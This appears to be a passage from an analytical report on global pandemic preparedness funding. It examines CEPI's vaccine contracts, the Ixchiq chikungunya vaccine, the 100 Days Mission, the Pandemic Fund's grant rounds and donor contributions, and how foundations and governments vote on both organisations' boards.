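CEPI has a point, because a policy that no manufacturer will sign produces no vaccines, and a contract binds a company in a way that a policy document on CEPI's website does not. But the contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot check the terms. In May 2023 CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) listed transparency as a core principle. That December, in Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI*, MSF's Access Campaign and three other groups asked CEPI to publish the terms of its partnership agreements. They pointed to the pandemic, when governments gave companies billions with few conditions on price or on sharing technology. Green (2023), in *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*, reported that the groups also wanted any pricing agreements made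 public.

Some outsiders have seen the contracts. CEPI commissioned the O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022) from a health law centre at Georgetown University, after a competition for the work. Halabi and colleagues, who wrote up that review, read 28 agreements with 17 partners. The contracts turned out to contain quite strong tools, among them:

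- Price: some contracts set lower prices for poorer countries, and others allow the cost of production plus a fixed percentage. CureVac had to match the lowest price it charged any similar buyer in a country of similar income. CEPI could audit AstraZeneca's claim that it was making no profit.
- Supply: output that CEPI had paid for went first to COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines.
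- Know-how: under a "public health licence", CEPI can hand the results of a project to another manufacturer if the first one does not keep its commitments.

CEPI got better terms from universities and newer, smaller biotechnology companies than from large, established firms, probably because the large firms had other options. Halabi and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi expected more profit, with fewer conditions, from selling directly to rich governments. A small company with one promising candidate and little cash is less able to turn down CEPI's terms.

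The good terms CEPI gets from a university may not last, because a university cannot make hundreds of millions of doses and will eventually have to negotiate with a large manufacturer. The terms did last for Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. Oxford's contract with CEPI shaped its contract with AstraZeneca, which promised to make no profit during the pandemic and to give priority to poorer countries. But Oxford wanted those terms too, and other small developers may care less about them. Halabi and colleagues suggest three-way contracts between CEPI, the developer and the government of the developer's home country, so that everyone's rights are clear before an emergency.

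Their evidence is one-sided, because they interviewed nine people from CEPI and none from the companies. Still, they had little reason to invent the finding about large firms, which is unflattering to CEPI, the organisation that paid for the review. CEPI also commissioned the O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI’s Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) to examine how it had built access into those contracts before the first licence. This review is the better test of CEPI's ordinary portfolio, because no rich government was bidding against CEPI for chikungunya doses during a pandemic.

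### Ixchiq's licence and the delays elsewhere

CEPI's one success, the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, has since raised safety concerns. The FDA had licensed it under an accelerated procedure because vaccinated people produced enough antibodies to make protection likely. No trial had yet measured whether they caught the disease less often, since chikungunya outbreaks are too unpredictable. In 2025 the French island of Réunion used the vaccine during a large outbreak. There were then reports of serious illness after vaccination, some of it resembling chikungunya, and of several deaths, mostly among older people. The European regulator restricted the vaccine's use in people over 65 in May and lifted the restriction in July. The FDA suspended the American licence in August.

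Clinical trials are poor at finding such harms. If a vaccine makes one person in a thousand seriously ill, a trial that vaccinates 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of recording no cases. If only older people face that risk and the trial vaccinates 300 of them, the chance is 74%. Regulators therefore learn about rare harms when a country starts vaccinating widely, which for an epidemic vaccine tends to be during an outbreak.

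Other countries' regulators can weigh the same evidence differently, since a teenager in an affected part of Brazil faces quite different risks from a retired tourist. Brazil approved Ixchiq in April 2025, and CEPI and the EU are supporting a large study there of how well it works, along with one that follows vaccinated pregnant women and their babies. The vaccine may still do what CEPI paid for, but the United States has suspended it, and it is the only licensed product in the regular portfolio so far.

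Progress on the other diseases has been slower than CEPI's staff expected. In 2019, Bernasconi and colleagues thought the Nipah vaccines would enter phase 1 within 18 to 24 months. Oxford's entered phase 1 in January 2024, more than two years late.

They had also described much of what could go wrong. Researchers had no international antibody standards for Lassa, MERS or Nipah, so results were hard to compare between laboratories. To create them, CEPI first had to help collect blood serum from survivors in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Mali and Nigeria. Where trials in people are impossible, the FDA can accept evidence from animals that a vaccine works, but it still requires human safety data and an animal in which the disease behaves much as it does in people. For several of these viruses, somebody first had to show that such an animal existed. CEPI decided to pay for this groundwork, which benefits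 every developer but isn't included in a count of licensed vaccines.

When the pandemic began, Oxford, Inovio and CureVac, which all had CEPI funding for work on Lassa, turned to COVID-19 vaccines. In its response to the mid-term review of its first business plan, CEPI (2021) explained that the reviewers ended their work in April 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on its operations, then separately assessed its response to COVID-19 up to that August. CEPI accepted the findings as a fair picture of an organisation in its third year.

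The pandemic is a good explanation for slow progress in 2020 and 2021, but a weaker one for the years since. A shortage of money probably also contributed, since CEPI raised only 60% of what it first sought for 2022–26. But so many vaccine candidates fail that two licences in nine years would have been an ambitious target anyway. The only disease to get a licensed vaccine was the one with paying customers, and the company that made the vaccine had started with its own money. That success is therefore weak evidence about whether push funding can finish a vaccine for Lassa or Nipah, where CEPI is needed most.

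### The 100 Days Mission

Since 2021 CEPI has organised much of its work around the 100 Days Mission, the goal of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The mission came out of the United Kingdom's G7 presidency that year and also covers diagnostic tests and treatments.

COVID-19 shows how demanding the 100-day goal is. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the United Kingdom became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. A 100-day vaccine would have been ready on 20 April. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* (Rodrigues and Plotkin, 2020) reports that by 28 May six candidates were in early human trials and one had reached a combined phase 2 and 3 trial. This was already very fast, and CEPI had started its first three COVID-19 projects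 by 23 January, when the world had 581 confirmed cases.

To save another seven months, researchers would have to do most of the work before anyone has seen the virus. New human viruses nearly always belong to a known family. A developer that has already tested a vaccine against one member of the family knows which protein to target, how to make the vaccine and roughly what dose is safe, and can then swap in the new virus's genetic sequence. CEPI had funded Oxford's earlier work on MERS, which helped Oxford switch quickly to COVID-19. *Invest in innovation*, CEPI's appeal to donors for its next five-year plan, allocates 60% of programme money to vaccines and virus families, 15% to platforms, 15% to networks that can be activated in an emergency, and 10% to work that spans these areas, including AI and biosecurity.

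The efficacy trial is harder to do early, because it cannot start until people are catching the disease. Pfizer's phase 3 trial for COVID-19 took 105 days from the first participant to the first results, even though the virus was widespread. People would therefore have to start using a 100-day vaccine based on safety data, antibody levels and experience with related viruses, while researchers were still measuring how well it worked. Ixchiq reached the market on similar evidence. In a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the likely benefit plainly justifies the added uncertainty for most adults, but regulators would have to watch for rare harms from the first day, and an early mistake might destroy public trust.

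Advocates of the mission often claim that it would have saved eight million lives in the last pandemic. The figure comes from *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* by Barnsley and colleagues (2024). They fitted a model of how the virus spread to each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number). They then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting much earlier, which resulted in about 8.3 million fewer deaths. When they added investment in manufacturing and health systems, so that doses were plentiful sooner, the reduction grew to about 11 million.

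An early vaccine would surely have saved a great many people, since most of the deaths came after April 2020. But the estimate assumes that a vaccine about as effective as the real ones is ready on time. Coronaviruses turned out to be rather easy to vaccinate against, whereas researchers have tried for four decades to develop an HIV vaccine without success. If the chance of a good vaccine in 100 days were one in three, the expected benefit in the same pandemic would be about 2.8 million lives saved. That is still enormous compared with the $3.6 billion that CEPI's plan costs, but CEPI's spending should not get all the credit, because the mission also depends on tests, factories and health services that others pay for. A faster vaccine is also of little use in a country that receives it a year late.

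The modelling also describes a capacity that does not exist yet. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission independently, published its fifth annual assessment in January 2026. Its summary of the assessment, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, concludes that the 100-day target is still out of reach in many areas, for vaccines as well as tests and treatments. Investment is falling, and large cuts to health and research budgets in 2025 interrupted work already in development. The secretariat also warns that the research depends heavily on a small number of funders.

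## How does the Pandemic Fund raise and award its money?

Governments supply almost all of the Pandemic Fund's money. By June 2025 donors had paid in $1.7 billion, two-fifths of it from the United States and only 2% from foundations. In three rounds between July 2023 and February 2026, the fund awarded $1.38 billion to 67 projects. But two years after the first awards, little more than a quarter of the money the board had approved for projects had left the World Bank.

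### From donor to health ministry

According to the World Bank, its member governments, intergovernmental bodies and private foundations can give to the fund. A donor signs an agreement with the Bank, which acts as trustee, and often pays in instalments. The trustee keeps the cash in bank deposits and short-term bonds until a project needs it.

The Governing Board, on which donor and recipient governments have equal numbers of seats, decides how much to award in each round. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) shows how much it had to work with on 30 June 2025, in millions of dollars:

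1,731.9 received from donors + 168.7 investment income − 925.4 already approved = 975.2 available

Donors had signed agreements for another $523 million, but that money does not count as available until they pay it.

Countries apply with one or more of the fund's 14 implementing entities. After an eligibility check, a Technical Advisory Panel of outside experts scores the proposals and recommends some, and the board decides which to fund. The trustee then sends the money to the entity, which takes responsibility for it and helps the country carry out the project.

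The competition can be quick. In the first round, the fund published its call in March 2023, closed it in May and chose the winners in July. Most of the delay came after the selection. According to the fund's first progress report, *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2024), the money reached the entities in early 2024, and most projects started between February and July. The projects in Cabo Verde and India started later. A typical project therefore waited seven months to a year after winning, then spent its first months largely on coordination, planning and procurement.

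Part of the wait probably comes from the number of organisations involved, since 84% of projects have two or more implementing entities, each with its own procedures. By June 2025, the board had approved $826 million for projects and the trustee had sent out $225 million.

Of every $100 that the board had approved by June 2025, $89.30 was for projects, $6.40 for the entities' fees and $4.30 for the fund's secretariat and the trustee. In a factsheet, the Pandemic Fund (2025) publicizes a much lower figure, putting the annual costs of the secretariat and trustee at 0.45% of cumulative contributions. This leaves out the entities' fees and compares one year's costs with several years' contributions. The percentage therefore falls as contributions accumulate, even if running costs stay the same. The secretariat and trustee budgets for the year to June 2026 total $13.8 million, which is 0.69% of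 $2 billion but only 0.46% of $3 billion.

An overhead of about 11% is not extravagant for work in dozens of countries. Some entities doubted whether their fees, capped at 7%, were adequate, according to the minutes of the fund's June 2025 board meeting (Pandemic Fund, 2025). At the same meeting, the board refused to raise the secretariat's budget. The fund's investment income has so far more than covered all these costs, but it is that large only because so much cash has remained in the fund's account.

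### Who has paid

The trustee's report lists separately what donors have paid, what they have signed for and what they have only pledged. The table gives the amounts in millions of US dollars as of 30 June 2025. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Donor | Paid | Signed, not yet paid | Only pledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 700 | – | 417 | 1,117 |
| European Commission | 248 | 234 | – | 482 |
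| Germany | 176 | – | – | 176 |
| Italy | 106 | 59 | – | 164 |
| Japan | 100 | 20 | – | 120 |
| South Korea | 20 | 40 | – | 60 |
| Australia | 20 | 39 | – | 59 |
| France | 43 | 12 | – | 55 |
| Spain | 28 | 23 | – | 51 |
| China | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| Indonesia | 30 | 20 | – | 50 |
| Saudi Arabia | 20 | 30 | – | 50 |
| Canada | 37 | – | – | 37 |
| Norway | 11 | 24 | – | 34 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 21 | – | 33 |
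| Ten other governments | 96 | – | – | 96 |
| Gates Foundation | 15 | – | – | 15 |
| Wellcome | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 9 | 1 | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,732** | **523** | **417** | **2,672** |

The three foundations had paid $35.9 million, or 2.1% of the money received. Their share of the money promised was lower, at 1.4%, because they had paid nearly all of their money while several governments still owed instalments. Private donors provided 19% of CEPI's core funding. To match that share, the foundations would have had to promise about $508 million instead of $37 million.

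Gates and Wellcome prefer CEPI to the Pandemic Fund, and committed roughly 13 times as much to it for 2022–26 alone. This may be because vaccine research has a few decisive steps that a foundation can pay for, whereas laboratories and health workers need money every year, which governments normally provide. China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which could all apply for the fund's grants, have together promised it $127 million, more than foundations have. India also has a grant from the fund.

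The Pandemic Fund also depends far more on the United States than CEPI does. The United States accounts for 42% of the money promised to the fund, compared with about 7% at CEPI. The fund's four largest donors together account for 73%.

### Three funding rounds

Each round pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers, and many projects combine them. Of the 37 countries in the first round, 25 were to get better surveillance, 29 better laboratories and 22 a larger or better-trained workforce. The projects cover both human and animal health because many new diseases come from animals.

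| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's decision | July 2023 | September–October 2024 | November 2025 |
| Money on offer | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Money awarded | $338 million | $547 million | $499.6 million |
| Projects funded | 19 | 28 | 20 |
| Applications | 179 | 146 | 98 (first phase) |
| Money requested | over $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.9 billion (first phase) |

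The second round includes $129 million that the board fast-tracked to countries with mpox, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. The third round had a separate second phase for regional bodies, so its demand figures are incomplete. Fourteen single countries received $12–25 million each, three groups of countries received $22–36 million each, and three regional bodies received about $40 million each (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

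The fund says its projects support 128 countries. Of these, 91 take part in a national or multi-country project, and the other 37 benefit only through a regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention.

Countries have asked for more than six times what the fund had to give. This shows demand for the money but is a poor measure of need, because a government loses little by applying for a grant it may not get. The number of applications has fallen from 179 in the first round to 98 in the main phase of the third, and implementing entities told the board in June 2025 of "application fatigue". The failure of about nine in ten first-round applications probably helps explain this fatigue. Each failed application took up time that officials could have spent on preparedness, although some applicants improved their proposals and tried again.

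Another drawback of open competition is that the countries least able to detect a new disease may also be the least able to write a winning proposal. If detection is a weakest-link good, these countries matter most. Guinea and Liberia, two of the three countries at the centre of the West African Ebola epidemic, won no grant of their own in three rounds, while Mexico and Türkiye each received about $25 million in the third.

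A new virus could also emerge in Mexico or Türkiye. The board tried to correct for poverty by giving priority to low-income and lower-middle-income countries in the third round, and 44% of all grants so far have gone to sub-Saharan Africa. But between otherwise equal proposals, it preferred those that would bring in more money from other sources, which must favour governments with money to spend.

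### What the evaluators found

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) carried out two reviews for the fund in late 2023. Each took less than two months and relied mostly on interviews. The reviews are independent in that outsiders wrote them, but the fund chose and paid BCG. The first projects had not yet started, so BCG could assess how the fund chose them but not whether they worked.

The Pandemic Fund's *Stocktaking Review* (2023) is largely favourable. BCG credited the fund with setting itself up quickly, attracting good proposals and getting ministries and international agencies to work together. The review left some basic questions open, including how the fund should choose its priorities, how it could tell countries about them in advance, and how it could ensure that its money leads to something that would not have happened anyway (additionality). According to the Pandemic Fund's *Minutes 8th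 Board Meeting* (2023), one lesson BCG presented to the board was that the process needed more time.

The second review, which the Pandemic Fund (2023) published as an evaluation of its technical panel, shows how rushed the first round was. The panel had 19 members after two resignations. They had three weeks to read 135 proposals, with two reviewers for each instead of the intended three, and then four days to discuss them all. At eight hours a day, that allowed about 14 minutes of discussion per proposal. The panel recommended 49 proposals and the board funded 19, so the board had to turn down 30 that its own experts had endorsed. At several of the other funders that BCG looked at, the panel's recommendation largely determines what gets funded.

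BCG found that the two reviewers gave similar scores to more than 85% of the proposals. But different pairs read different proposals, and nobody adjusted for strict or generous reviewers, so the ranking could be wrong even when each pair agreed. For example, if one of two equally good proposals went to a pair that usually gives 100 points out of 130 and the other to a pair that usually gives 85, the first would rank higher. The scoring also didn't account for a country's risk of outbreaks.

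Many of the people BCG interviewed objected to the World Health Organization's role. Mike Ryan, a senior WHO official, chaired the panel, and WHO was also an implementing entity, so the panel would score WHO's own projects. BCG found that the panel had followed the fund's conflict-of-interest rules, but noted that comparable funders often bar employees of implementing entities from leading their panels.

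The trustee's later accounts make the objection look more serious. By June 2025, WHO was the implementing entity for $397 million of the $826 million approved for projects, or 48%. A rival agency could reasonably suspect an uneven contest, though this share doesn't prove favouritism, since WHO is an obvious partner for a health ministry and the panel only advises the board. The board had asked for a greater variety of entities in the third round, and WHO is not listed as an entity for any of that round's 20 projects.

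The fund acted on the simpler criticisms fairly soon. It began rewriting the application form before the second review ended, and it kept the second call open from December 2023 to May 2024. By June 2025 the implementing entities were telling the board that the application process had become clearer and that the panel's comments helped countries improve rejected proposals.

The Fund took much longer to change how it set priorities, and its board approved a measure of each country's risk and need only in November 2025. The Pandemic Fund's *Call for Proposals* uses this measure for the fourth round, which opened in April 2026. Only 15 high-risk countries that have never had a single-country grant can apply, including Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Haiti. They have a year to apply, and the panel reviews each application as it arrives. *The Pandemic Fund*, a notice for charities from Scotland's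 International Development Alliance, puts the money available at $244 million, or about $16 million per country.

The new system suits a weakest-link good much better. It came two and a half years after BCG raised the question of priorities, and in the meantime the fund awarded more than $900 million under the older system.

### From application to result: Ethiopia

Ethiopia won a grant in the first round. It would have applied in spring 2023 and been chosen that July, and its project seems to have started between February and July 2024. The grant was for an electronic system to report suspected outbreaks, for upgrading and connecting human and veterinary laboratories, and for extra staff and supplies in an emergency.

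Speed is the natural way to judge such a project, and the fund uses a standard called 7-1-7. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete the first response measures within seven days after that. An electronic alert system should shorten the first two steps, and a connected laboratory network should help confirm what the disease is.

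The fund's latest results give these times only for its projects as a group, so they do not show whether Ethiopia has become faster. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), a board statement with an attached factsheet, says that projects from the first two rounds tracked 31 outbreaks in this way, up from five in the previous report. Of the 31, 52% met all three targets, up from 14%.

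The rise from 14% to 52% is weak evidence of improvement. A share of five outbreaks would have to be a multiple of 20%, so the 14% must refer to some other group. The 52% represents only 16 of 31 outbreaks. The countries that started measuring first may also be better organised, and without a comparison to similar countries that received no grant, nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the fund.

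The Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026) has more to say about what the projects have delivered in each of the three areas:

- Surveillance: 168 new surveillance sites, and 103 more at airports, ports and other points of entry.
- Laboratories: 353 new or upgraded facilities, and improvements to more than 400 systems for transporting samples.
- Workforce: training for almost 90,000 community health workers, 3,298 laboratory technicians, 2,402 field epidemiologists and 2,393 veterinarians, among others.

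These are useful, and the real totals may be higher, since the figures cover only some of the projects. But the figures only count what the projects did, and a trained epidemiologist may leave the job or never get the money to travel to an outbreak. Seventy-one percent of projects reported a better capacity to detect disease, but they were judging their own work.

The headline figure of more than 12,000 strengthened facilities needs especially careful reading. The executive summary calls them "surveillance systems" in one place and "health facilities" in another. By the date of these results, the trustee had sent out $225 million for projects. Even if the projects had spent all of it on those facilities, and nothing on training 140,000 people, they would have spent an average of less than $19,000 per facility. Either most of the improvements were small or other funders paid for much of the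 work.

### The $10.5 billion gap

In early 2022, WHO and the World Bank gave the G20 their estimate of the preparedness gap. *Building Pandemic Resilience*, the Pandemic Fund's appeal for 2025–27, explains that the $10.5 billion a year has to come from abroad for five years, and that poorer countries have to add twice as much from their own budgets.

That makes $31.5 billion a year, close to the total of about $30 billion given in WHO's *Strengthening Health Emergency Preparedness, Response and Resilience* (2023). The $10.5 billion is therefore the third that would come from outside funders. In 2021, the independent panel that proposed the fund estimated this share at about $10 billion, so the two estimates agree, though both were made for the G20 within a year of each other.

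The estimate depends heavily on how much countries can pay themselves. If they paid only half of their $21 billion, outside funders would have to provide $21 billion instead of $10.5 billion. Many of these governments struggle to pay for basic health care, so the true gap could easily be larger than the official one. But the estimate covers all of preparedness, and a cheaper programme limited to the worst-equipped countries might deliver much of the benefit.

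The fund is small on any of these figures. Its awards have averaged about $460 million a year since the first call, or 4% of the gap. In the year to June 2025 it paid out $139 million for projects, a little over 1% of the gap. Everything donors have promised since 2022 would cover less than four months of the gap.

The fund estimates that surveillance, laboratories and workforce need $4–5 billion a year in foreign money. It hopes to meet this need by awarding $1 billion a year and attracting $4.80 from international partners for every dollar. The plan depends heavily on the assumption that the partners would not have spent their money on preparedness anyway. If they would have, the fund's $1 billion a year covers only a fifth to a quarter of the need. The fund makes the same assumption when it describes its portfolio as worth $11.5 billion.

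### The appeal for another $2 billion

By April 2024 donors had promised just over $2 billion. The fund then asked for at least $2 billion more, to cover July 2025 to June 2027. The United States was the first large donor to respond, in July 2024, and Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024) reported a further $54 million from Germany. The full American offer would cover a third of the target, but the US Treasury's *United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution* (2024) describes the contribution as planned and the amount as a maximum.

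A year later the United States had paid $250 million of its new $667 million pledge. The trustee's total for the country was $1,117 million, which equals the original pledge of $450 million plus the new one, and the United States had paid $700 million of this. The remaining $417 million had no signed agreement, although the fund had set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for turning new pledges into contributions. No other donor had an unsigned pledge.

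In March 2026 the board stated that 28 countries and foundations had "committed" nearly $3 billion. In a June 2026 factsheet, the Pandemic Fund described the same amount as "pledged", which is the safer word. Less than $1 billion of it can have been pledged since April 2024, so the appeal had raised under half of its $2 billion target with little more than a year to go. If the total still includes the unsigned American money, donors had firmly committed less than $600 million towards that target.

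The fund had $975 million uncommitted in June 2025, although its appeal had warned that it would use up most of its resources by then. It had this much left because donors paid in another $448 million over the preceding year and the board made no awards between October 2024 and November 2025. The third round then awarded about half of the $975 million. A donor might fairly ask why it should hurry to pay a fund that cannot yet spend what it has. The fund can answer that countries will plan several years ahead only if they know the money is there, but this argument would be stronger if projects started sooner.

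The Pandemic Fund's finances remain "fragile and voluntary", according to *Priya Basu, the Pandemic Fund* (2026), a podcast interview summary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Basu, who heads the fund's secretariat, hopes the fund will triple in size, and the summary reports that it still has the Trump administration's support. Much depends on whether that support extends to the missing $417 million. To replace that money, the three foundations would have to give about 12 times as much as they have promised so far.

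## Who decides how the money is used, and how much say do the foundations keep?

Foundations have one of the 12 votes on CEPI's board and one of the 21 on the Pandemic Fund's, and they cannot block a decision on their own on either board. Most of CEPI's votes belong to people who don't represent donors. Most of the Pandemic Fund's belong to governments, half of them from countries that can receive its grants. The foundations still have more influence than their votes give them, mainly at CEPI, where their staff have held advisory posts and they fund the organisation that tracks progress towards CEPI's main goal.

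### CEPI's independent majority

CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) give three board seats to governments or international organisations that fund CEPI, one to a foundation, and eight to independent members, who sit as individuals. WHO, CEPI's chief executive, the institution that holds CEPI's money, and the chairs of two advisory groups attend board meetings without a vote.

In December 2025, Japan, Indonesia, Germany and Wellcome held the four investor seats on CEPI's board, so Gates had none. But the foundation seat rotates, and Katey Owen, who directs Gates's work on vaccines and neglected tropical diseases, has since taken it over from Wellcome's Alex Pym (Rogers, *Global health leaders join CEPI’s Board and expert groups*). MedNous' *CEPI appoints board members* (2026) dates that announcement to 2 April. Another Gates official, Anita Zaidi, joined the board as an investor member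 in 2022.

CEPI's board includes independent members to keep CEPI from becoming an extension of its donors' own programmes. A German official on the board must act in CEPI's interest, like every other member, but also works for a government that has views on where the money should go. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority of the members attending, so the eight independent members can outvote all four investors.

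This protection stops any donor from packing the board, but it also lets the independent members largely choose their own successors, for terms that can add up to ten years. Outsiders cannot vote a member off. A committee nominates the independents and the full board ratifies the choice, as CEPI (2026) sets out in the committee's terms of reference. The committee has to cooperate with the donors' council, but independents make up two-thirds of the board.

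CEPI's independent members can also have ties to the drug industry. Until this year one of the eight was David Reddy, who heads IFPMA, the drug makers' international federation. Luc Debruyne, who took his seat, used to run GSK's vaccine business. CEPI needs people who know how companies make vaccines, but they may tend to see contracts from the manufacturer's side.

### When the investors have to agree

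Donors have their own body, the Investors Council. Under CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022), any donor that has signed an agreement to pay into CEPI's general fund can join, and its membership lasts as long as the agreement. India helped found CEPI but is not a listed donor, so it seems not to be entitled to join. A donor that misses a payment may only observe the council, and for no more than six months.

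The council elects the four investor members of the board. Governments and foundations vote separately, so governments cannot choose who represents the foundations. Council members also receive the board's papers, under a non-disclosure agreement.

How much say the council has over an award depends on the size of the award:

- Up to $50 million, a small committee of the board can approve it. The committee's terms of reference, which CEPI (2026) updated in March, require three board members for a decision and reserve no place for an investor.
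- Between $50 million and $100 million, the full board decides, unless it has delegated the decision.
- Above $100 million, the Investors Council has to approve the award before the board makes the final decision.

For these large awards, the council applies two tests. More than half of the votes cast have to be in favour, with one vote per donor, and the donors in favour also have to account for more than half of the money. CEPI weighs each donor's money as

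weight = contributions in the current period + ½ × contributions in earlier periods

On the totals in CEPI's ledger, private donors have a weight of 349 + ½ × 237 ≈ $468 million out of $3,163 million, or 15%. Their share is 20% if COVID-19 money does not count. These shares are approximate because the ledger includes some pledges without a signed agreement. On these figures, Gates and Wellcome together would need the support of governments with roughly another third of the money to block an award. Their share is smaller in the per-donor vote, where they are two of more than 30 donors.

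The investors' veto applies to little of CEPI's regular portfolio. Under the current rules, none of the 2019 Lassa awards would need the council's consent, and the small committee could approve both of Valneva's chikungunya awards on its own.

The investors have more say over changes to CEPI's articles. Two-thirds of all members (the voting board members plus the Investors Council) must agree to an amendment, including a majority of the council and at least five of the eight independents, so neither group can change the articles alone.

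The two advisory groups have no such powers. The Scientific Advisory Committee advises on the science, and the Joint Coordination Group brings together health and development organisations that help CEPI's vaccines reach people quickly and fairly. The board must consider a range of outside views, but under the articles it cannot give either group authority over CEPI's affairs.

### How recipients joined the Pandemic Fund's board

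The Pandemic Fund could have ended up under its donors' control. *A Scoping Review of Governance Challenges in International Health* (Transparency International Global Health, August 2022) reported that a World Bank white paper had suggested giving votes to the founding donors and only observer status to WHO. When the Bank's board approved the fund in June 2022, the structure was still undecided and talks about a role for civil society were under way, according to Devex's *World Bank approves creation of ambitious pandemic preparedness fund*.

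Over the following ten weeks, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Sanjay Pradhan, then head of the Open Government Partnership, pressed for poorer countries and civil society to have an equal voice with full voting rights. By the time the board first met in September, recipient governments had as many seats as donor governments. Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right* attributes the change to criticism that donors dominated the board. Civil society groups won two seats "after heavy lobbying", in Gold's words. Their first representatives served interim terms of six or seven months, and the groups were to select full-term representatives during 2023, according to Pandemic Action Network's *The Pandemic Fund Action Hub*.

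The rules the board adopted that month, the Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), give nine of the 21 votes to donor governments, nine to recipient governments, one to foundations and other non-profit donors, and two to civil society. Two co-chairs run the meetings and give up their votes, but their countries can appoint someone to vote in their place. The current co-chairs, a former finance minister of Indonesia and Rwanda's health minister, both come from countries that can apply for grants.

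The Pandemic Fund allocates donor governments' seats according to how much each government has contributed. It divides their total contributions by the number of seats, and any government that has contributed more than the resulting amount gets its own seat. It then repeats the calculation for the remaining governments and seats until no government is above the threshold. The governments still without a seat form groups that share the remaining seats.

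For example, governments had signed for or paid about $2,217 million by June 2025, which would make the first threshold $246 million. The United States ($700 million) and the European Commission ($482 million) exceeded it. The other governments accounted for $1,035 million, and dividing that by the seven remaining seats gives a second threshold of $148 million, which Germany and Italy met. The third threshold would be $139 million. Japan, at $120 million, would miss it and share the last five seats with 20 other governments. The fund counts only money due before the next reallocation, so the result may differ.

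The formula limits large donors quite strictly. The United States provided almost a third of that money but has one vote, because no donor may hold more than one seat. Foundations paid the least for their seat. Three of them share it and gave $37 million in total, while governments gave an average of $246 million per seat. Canada also gave $37 million and, on these figures, would have to share a seat.

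### How the Pandemic Fund votes

The board normally decides by consensus, and a member can record an objection without blocking the decision. If consensus fails, any voting member can call for a vote. The proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of those present in each of two groups, one of donor governments and foundations and the other of recipient governments and civil society.

If everyone attends, a proposal needs seven of the donor side's ten votes and eight of the recipient side's eleven, so four members on either side can block it. To block a proposal, the foundations would need three donor governments to join them, and the two civil society members would need two recipient governments.

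Recipients can thus stop the donors from imposing a rule on them, which they can't do at CEPI. But if they block a round of grants, they lose the money and the donors lose nothing. Donors and recipients also have nine seats each, although a recipient seat represents about 14 of the 128 countries the fund supports, on average, and a donor seat represents fewer than three of the 25 donor governments. A recipient member from a large country might have little reason to press the case of a small neighbour with weak laboratories.

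| | CEPI | Pandemic Fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Voting seats** | 12: three governments or international organisations, one foundation, eight independents | 21: nine donor governments, nine recipient governments, one for foundations, two for civil society |
| **Votes** | Simple majority of those attending; three-quarters of all members for debts, auditors, lawsuits or a merger | Consensus, or two-thirds of each side |
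| **Vetoes** | Investors Council on awards over $100 million; council and independents on rule changes | Any four members of either side, if all attend |
| **Conflicts of interest** | Members avoid conflicts unless the board authorises them, and declare interests in proposed deals | Separate framework; someone from outside WHO leads expert discussion of WHO's projects |
| **Publication** | Rules and summaries of board meetings; most contracts confidential | Rules and minutes of board meetings; committee discussions confidential |

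The Pandemic Fund's design creates conflicts of interest, because a recipient government on the board may have its own application under review. The fund's *Governance Documents* include a framework for handling such cases. The rule on WHO's projects also applies widely, since WHO was the implementing entity for almost half of the project money approved by June 2025.

The Pandemic Fund is more open than CEPI about its board. It publishes minutes on its *Board Meetings* page, whereas CEPI publishes short summaries. CEPI's summary for March 2023, for example, lists new appointments, records that no member declared a new conflict of interest, and reports what the Investors Council had discussed (CEPI, 2023). The Pandemic Fund's committees are much more closed. Under the Fund's rules, committee members may not comment publicly on their work unless the co-chairs and secretariat agree (Pandemic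 Fund, 2025).

### Power without public accountability

Just before the Pandemic Fund's launch, Clark and Pradhan asked in *Here we go again* (2022) whether "G-20 governments and wealthy private foundations" would make its decisions. The worry is that foundations gain a say over public policy without answering to the public. Voters who can remove a government for spending health money badly have no such power over the trustees of the Gates Foundation or Wellcome. At CEPI, a foundation representative helps direct money that is more than four-fifths public.

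The foundations have a say partly because governments invited them in, not only because they gave money. But voters in Germany or Japan can at least indirectly hold their countries' representatives to account, while people in Sierra Leone, where Lassa fever occurs, have no such way to hold a donor government or a foundation to account.

MSF and its allies have made a related complaint about CEPI as a whole. The lawyer Ellen 't Hoen said in *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019) that an organisation working in the public interest has to disclose the terms of its partnerships. Katy Athersuch of MSF objected that civil society had no representative on CEPI's board. Transparency International Global Health also criticised the Pandemic Fund's "top-down governance", noting that civil society had only two of the 21 votes.

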